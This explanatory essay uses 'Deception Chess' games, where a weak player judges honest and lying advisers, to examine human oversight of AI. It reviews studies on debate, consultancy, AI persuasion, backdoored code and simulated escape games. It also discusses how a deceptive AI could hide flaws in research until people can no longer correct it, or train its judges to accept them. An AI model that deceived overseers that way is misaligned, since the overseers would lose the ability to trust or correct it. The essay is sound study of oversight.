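The player first finds an engine of about their own strength and uses its advice in many games against other engines. These games give the player and adviser a joint rating. The player then repeats this with a series of stronger engines, each about 300 points above the last. Finally, the player gets advice from two of these engines at once, without knowing which is which, and repeats the test with different pairs.

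The test has three versions. In the first, the player sees only each engine's preferred move and its evaluation. In the second, the player can also look at the continuations up to a certain depth. In the third, the player may use the engines in any way, including playing them against each other from the current position, but this uses the player's own time.

Suppose the player reaches a rating of 1900 with advice from the weaker engine alone and 2200 with the stronger one alone. A rating near 2200 when both give advice would mean that the player can usually tell whose advice to follow. If the player is only guessing, the expected rating depends on the model. In the every-move model it should be about 2050. In the blunder model it should be closer to 1900, because most of the harm comes from the weaker engine's blunders. For example, if the weaker engine blunders on 5% of moves and the stronger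 on 1%, a player who follows the weaker engine for 40 moves avoids every blunder in 13% of games, compared with 67% for the stronger engine. Choosing between them at random on each move gives 30%, which is closer to the weaker engine's figure.

The commenter expected a weaker second engine to do relatively more harm when the two engines are close in strength and when both are far above the player. They most wanted to know how these effects trade off, for instance whether a player finds it easier to tell apart engines rated 1800 and 2100 or engines rated 2700 and 3300. Beyond some engine strength, the player might always be guessing. The player might even side with the worse engine, because it is closer to their own level and agrees with them more often.

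This last possibility is important for oversight because a judge could then be drawn to worse advice without any deception. The test would also give later experiments a baseline. If a judge can't tell an adviser rated 2700 from one rated 3300 when both are trying to help, there is little point in testing whether the judge can identify a liar among advisers of that strength by the quality of their moves.

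The test has practical problems. An engine's speed or choice of opening might reveal its identity. Weak engines make different mistakes than people do, and ratings far above the human range are hard to calibrate. Strong players also draw more games for the same difference in rating, so the results would differ less between two strong engines even if the player could tell them apart.

### Whether a wide gap leaves only general principles

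Zane worried that the first game's success might not hold if the judge were a novice and the advisers were as strong as Magnus Carlsen. Alex also thought his result would probably not hold with a larger gap. The gap in that game was already 700 points, so Alex would expect to score less than two points in 100 games against one of his advisers.

After the second game, a reader argued that judges might fail once the skill gap became too wide. The judge would then be able to follow only general principles, which both sides can appeal to, and not the details that decide which side is right. The reader therefore doubted that debate could keep AI systems safe.

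Much of Max's game fits this account, since his advisers argued mostly about strategy. The decisive blunder fits less well, because White needed only one move to refute it. The judge can check some concrete arguments even when the skill gap is very wide.

Judges in Willis's debates had the opposite problem, losing track of concrete lines where the skill gap was small or absent. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero are also hard to reconcile with the reader's claim, because they improved from moves and lines without any stated principles. But they knew nobody had chosen the lines to mislead them.

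The cases suggest that oversight depends on how many moves it takes to refute the bad advice, compared with how many the judge can reliably check. A wider skill gap makes oversight harder mainly because a stronger liar can find mistakes that take more moves to refute. But the liar won't necessarily use them, and an honest adviser can sometimes choose a move that is easier to defend. On this view, there is no single rating difference at which oversight stops working.

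To test this, an experimenter could keep the same judges and vary the advisers' strength and the length of the refutation separately. Miller and colleagues called for experiments with players of different relative strengths in 2020. The two games of Deception Chess don't isolate the effect of the skill gap, because almost everything else changed along with it.

### Oversight at a gap of 400 points

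Researchers have varied the skill gap systematically by using language models in place of people. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had 14 models play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer. Each model played both roles against the others, except that two of the games were each missing one model. Engels and colleagues then used the Elo formula to calculate two ratings for each model in each game from the results, one as overseer and one as opponent.

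They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play it, then rise in a straight line, and level off once further ability no longer helps. The slope of the line matters most, because if overseers gain more from extra ability than their opponents do, oversight gets easier as both improve.

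The effect of ability differed from game to game. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In a game where one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it, extra ability helped the model hiding the flaw more than the inspector. This was mainly because more capable models were better at producing a flawed program that worked, and the flaws in those working programs were no more likely to escape notice.

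Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate the chance of successful oversight when the opponent's general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a hidden flaw | 10.0% |
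| Wargames | Prevent a model's escape in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is only 1.7 points above chance, because a judge who picks between two answers at random is right 50% of the time. It is much higher than the estimates for the other games, but random play almost never succeeds in those.

The estimates also cover oversight in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose the overseer's role is easy enough to give it a 400-point advantage over an equally capable model. Against a model 400 points more capable, that advantage disappears, so the overseer succeeds half the time. With an intermediate model halfway between them, the overseer in each stage has a 200-point advantage and succeeds 76% of the time, so both stages succeed 58% of the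 time. If neither role has an advantage, splitting the same gap lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%. The table assumes the best number of stages for each game.

These numbers are less certain than their decimal places suggest. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a gap of 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap assume that the lines continue beyond the data. The debates used only 20 questions from each of four collections. Engels and colleagues played only single stages, and they assumed the stages were independent when they multiplied the chances. They also acknowledge that the models deceived because they were instructed to, and that two advanced debaters might cooperate against the judge. The models date from early 2025 or before, and later ones may follow different lines.

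The table also can't be used to work out Alex's or Max's chances. A 400-point lead on Chatbot Arena means that people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time, which has no fixed relation to a 400-point lead in chess. For chess, it would be useful to rate people as judges separately from their strength as players. With enough games, these ratings would show how much success at judging depends on the skill gap, and whether some weak players are unusually good judges.

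### Later attempts

In early 2024 Land posted a simpler version of the experiment, also titled "Deception Chess", and called it a playground for testing ideas. Advisers discuss the quality of moves in a single position, and the player then learns the best answer. Some rounds might have no deceivers, which would provide the comparison with honest advice that Zane's games lacked. Land expected the player's account afterwards to be the most valuable part, especially on whether deceptive advice looks different from honest advice.

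No results from this version seem to have been published, and no later series with human judges seems to exist. In 2025, LessWrong's index of chess posts still listed Land's post as the most recent one about Deception Chess.

Programs can play more games than volunteers could. In a 2026 study of language models playing chess as a team, with 20 games per condition, Le Mercier and colleagues found that a deceptive teammate hurt the team more than a weak but honest one. In the test with pairs of engines, a simple script and a fairly weak engine could replace the person who chooses between the recommendations. This would allow thousands of games, but it would measure how well the weak engine judges advice, and a person might be better or worse at it. The commenter who designed the test did not plan to run either version, because they doubted that any result would change people's minds about larger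 questions of AI risk.

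## What the games show about overseeing AI systems

Zane designed Deception Chess to test whether people could let AI systems do alignment research for them. OpenAI had published a plan of this kind a year earlier. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, proposes training AI systems with human feedback, then training systems to help people evaluate AI output, and finally training systems to do alignment research themselves. Human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing this work instead of producing their own. The plan assumes that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI assistance. A later defence, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, calls the goal modest, since the AI system only has to make more progress on alignment than people can.

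In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike explains the belief with an example from programming. People miss many of the bugs in a large program, but if a language model points to a possible bug, checking it is much easier than finding it. OpenAI had some early evidence for this. People found 50% more flaws in summaries when they had critical comments from a model, and the comments also helped with summaries that people had written to be plausible but wrong.

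The plan includes the caveat that the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if they are not aligned. People would then be reviewing work from a system that may be deliberately misleading them, which is roughly the position Alex was in.

### Judging work and producing it

Alex's experience in the first game supports OpenAI's belief. In his comments in *Deception Chess*, he says that judging whether a move was better than the recommended alternatives was much easier than finding the best move himself. He did not think the assumption in OpenAI's plan could be refuted.

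The player's task was easier in one respect than that of someone reviewing proposals for keeping an AI system safe, because one of his three advisers was honest. The recommendations therefore usually included a decent move, and he only had to compare them. A reviewer who receives a single proposal has to decide whether it is good enough, and even the best of several proposals may be dangerous.

Critics of the belief that checking an answer is easier than finding one argue that it comes from problems whose answers are easy to check, such as guessing a password. For other problems, checking is harder. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. Defenders answer that a reviewer can send back any program that is unclear. This works less well against a hostile author, who can write a program that seems clear but contains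 a trick.

The two sides disagree in the same way about everyday examples. Reviewing a scientific paper takes less work than writing one, but this is partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. Defenders think a reasonable chance of catching a mistake is enough, and that a second AI system can look for flaws so that the reviewer only has to check the ones it reports. They would be more troubled by flaws that remain hard to recognise after someone has pointed them out. They looked for examples in a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could see the trick fairly quickly once someone showed it to them. The critics reply that people would rarely notice such flaws even if they were common, and that the unreliability of juries suggests they exist.

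Chess is a good place to look for flaws that a judge can't verify even after they are pointed out, because an engine establishes which side is right. When Max was about to capture the rook in the second game, one move on the board would have proved the blunder. But in Willis's second debate, nem, an amateur, had Stockfish's refutation of h4 and still could not see after twelve half-moves why Black was winning, even though Willis had chosen the position for amateurs. The example isn't conclusive, because a good explanation might have helped nem more than the engine's moves did.

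Nobody seems to have measured how often flaws in alignment research are this hard to verify. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* accepts that this research may be easier to judge than to produce, but says judging it is currently difficult. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that some types are easier to evaluate than others. If so, people could safely delegate some types long before the rest.

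### How chess differs from real oversight

The games probably overstate how well people would oversee AI systems, because the judge's task is easier in chess. The rules are fixed and the judge can see the whole board. An adviser can recommend only legal moves, and the judge can work out the immediate effect of each one. An AI system, however, could propose a method that depends on facts no person knows.

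The judge and the honest adviser also agree on the goal, which is checkmate. Zane thought that people working on alignment have an equally clear goal, survival. But a reviewer can't use survival to score a single piece of research, and experts can disagree about whether the research was a step forward. The agreed goal therefore also biases the games towards success, though if Zane is right, this bias is smaller than the one from the fixed rules.

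Judges can rehearse moves, at least in their heads, and advisers could partly play out a line in the chat, despite Zane's objection to rehearsals. Researchers can similarly try a method on a small model. But nobody can safely test how a system will behave once it is too capable for people to correct, so the bias towards success is largest for questions about that behaviour.

In chess, bad advice also tends to lose a pawn or a piece within a few moves, as 17.d6 did, and the judge can remember who gave it. A flaw in an alignment method might not show for years, and a deceptive system would try to hide it until people could no longer do anything about it, so people overseeing real AI systems would have fewer chances to learn which advisers to distrust.

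Zane also worried about the number of attempts. Alex faced only a few serious attempts to deceive him, while AI systems that do much of the research would have many opportunities, and one success might be enough. A judge who has a 90% chance of catching each attempt has only about a 12% chance of catching 20 in a row.

Other features of the chess games made the judges more likely to fail than real overseers would be. Alex and Max had three hours for a whole game, while a research team can spend weeks on one result. The judges also had no tools, whereas real overseers can run programs, search the literature and ask other AI systems for criticism. How much these advantages help depends on how AI companies use them. Competition may leave reviewers little time, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using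 scalable oversight methods in production.

Two of the three advisers were lying, probably a larger share than developers would expect among their own systems. This again biases the games towards failure. But the rules also helped the judge by guaranteeing that one adviser was honest. If the advisers had been copies of one model, they might all have had the same hidden aim, and then none would have objected when Blake recommended taking the rook. The guarantee probably matters more than the number of liars, because one objection is enough if the judge can check it.

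### Debate and single advisers outside games

Most people who consult an AI system have only one adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens this to "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer and a judge questions the model. Researchers use consultancy as a baseline for debate, and they usually assign the model the wrong answer half the time.

Two studies from 2024 shaped the later work. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. The debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, which stood in for a gap in skill. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* used weaker language models instead of people as judges. Debate again beat consultancy, but it was not clearly better than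 letting the judge answer alone. One caveat in the paper is that consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant is wrong so often.

Two newer trials used human judges and recorded their answers before and after the arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19, and asked them whether claims about the disease were true. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and the judges could question them over three rounds.

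In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology. The advisers were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, and had no hidden text to draw on. The table gives the share of correct answers in both trials.

| Trial and method | Before | After |
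|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate followed by a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In both trials, people became more accurate after a debate and slightly less accurate after hearing a single adviser. Accuracy rose 16 points after a debate in the second trial, but those judges started below the 50% that guessing would give. Their final score isn't clearly better than guessing, because with roughly 100 people per condition it has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points.

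The best result came from combining several judges' answers and giving more weight to the confident ones. When Carro and colleagues had people discuss the debate before answering again, their accuracy did not improve further. Judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy, but it was too high. Those who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, so Nem's wrong choice at 75% confidence was not unusual.

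Based on figures that Rahman and colleagues report, judges with a single adviser ended with the correct answer in about 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for it, and in about 37% when the adviser argued against it. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49.3% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one.

These figures give a rough threshold like the one in the 2020 oracle proposal. If the adviser argues for the truth with probability p, the judge's expected accuracy is

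0.84p + 0.37(1 − p).

When p is above about 0.7, this exceeds the 70% that judges reached after debate. Debate protects the judge from a deceptive adviser but loses some accuracy when the adviser is honest, because somebody always argues for the wrong answer. The threshold is approximate, since people would probably trust an adviser more if they knew it was usually right.

### Recognising a good answer

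Alex said he recognised good moves once he saw them. Two related studies from 2026 suggest that this is harder when the suggestions come from one AI model that is mistaken.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people questions on which a model had little confidence and showed them its two most likely answers with explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it got wrong. Xu and colleagues also tried splitting questions into smaller tasks. This helped with some subjects but did not help people detect deception, perhaps because the smaller tasks were about the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI system in it was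 deceiving anyone.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them about AI behaviour, such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three answered 62.5% of the questions correctly without help, 61.7% with one kind of AI assistance and 64.5% with another.

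Within these averages, the groups' accuracy rose on questions the model got right but fell on questions it got wrong, from 36.7% to 20.6% with the first kind of assistance and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the second. People therefore corrected fewer of the model's mistakes, which matters for oversight because correcting mistakes is the reason to have a human overseer. Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so something other than the assistance may explain part of the difference.

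The first kind of assistance comes close to a direct test of what Alex described. People saw up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason, and did not know which one the model preferred. When the model's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about lying, and 16% on a set about values. Choosing at random from three would have given 33%. These questions had misled the model, so they may have misled people too. Unlike Alex, the people also had no honest adviser who could object to the others' reasons.

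### Persuasion and deception

Aphyer, one of the liars in the first game, took some comfort from how badly he had played. He wrote in *Deception Chess* that such games are very difficult and that people may be specialised for them. He thought that if AI systems become superhuman gradually, social deception would plausibly be one of the last skills in which they surpass people.

Later evidence on persuasion, a related skill, points the other way. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In one experiment, AI systems and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, tried to change strangers' views on British policy questions. The debaters chose the questions and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters shifted opinions by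 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking with a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking with an AI system raised it by about 21 pence.

Persuasion can be open and truthful, whereas deception means leading someone to believe something false, usually while hiding one's aim. The persuaders in this study argued for an assigned position on questions with no correct answer, and nobody was there to contradict them. Aphyer had to conceal his aim for two and a half hours from a judge who knew that two advisers were lying, with an honest adviser in the same chat. The study therefore doesn't refute his guess. Nor do the Mafia games that Engels and colleagues ran, because the models in those games deceived other models.

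One finding makes the guess less reassuring. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims made in the conversations and found that the share that was inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the other party had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. An adviser would apparently lose little by inventing facts, at least with listeners who have no second adviser and no time to check.

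The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited them to the debaters' speed and message length. Under that limit, they did no better than the debaters after further coaching. Short messages might therefore give a judge some protection, which supports the commenters who wanted limits on what advisers could write in Deception Chess.

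The AI systems' effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. This fading is little help to an overseer who has to approve or reject something at the end of the conversation.

Whether persuasive AI systems make oversight worse depends on how people use them. In the 2024 results, more persuasive advisers helped the judge when they argued against each other but harmed the judge when there was only one. The finding about inaccurate claims is therefore most worrying when a person relies on a single chatbot, as is usually the case.

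### Training better judges

Professional Go players improved after 2017, which suggests that another approach is to make the judge stronger. A judge who knows more can follow longer refutations and so catch more bad advice.

So far, training has not improved people's persuasiveness in the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI system and see what it would have written in their place. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, a statistically insignificant gain that the researchers contrast with board games. The difference makes sense if the AI systems win by writing more, since a person can copy a better opening move but cannot type 300 words in a second. The coaching was also for the persuaders, but for oversight it would be more useful to know whether training helps listeners spot false claims.

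Training with an engine works in Go because players can trust the engine. Its developers trained it to win, and anyone can see that it does. Alignment research has no result as clear as a won game to check an AI system's advice against. If a system with a hidden aim taught people to judge research, it could teach them to accept the kind of flaw it intended to use later, and their growing agreement with it would look like progress. OpenAI described a milder version of this risk in 2022, when it warned that AI assistance could amplify subtle biases and vulnerabilities in the assistant.

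Judges could instead practise on research whose mistakes people have already found, or on work in which trainers have planted flaws. They would not need to trust an AI system for this, but what they learned would have to carry over to new work. Go professionals improved mainly in the opening, where positions repeat, and hardly at all in the middle game. Carro and colleagues tested a small carry-over of this kind by asking some people, after a debate, about a different claim on the same topic. These people were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original claim before the debate, and the result was not significantly better than guessing.
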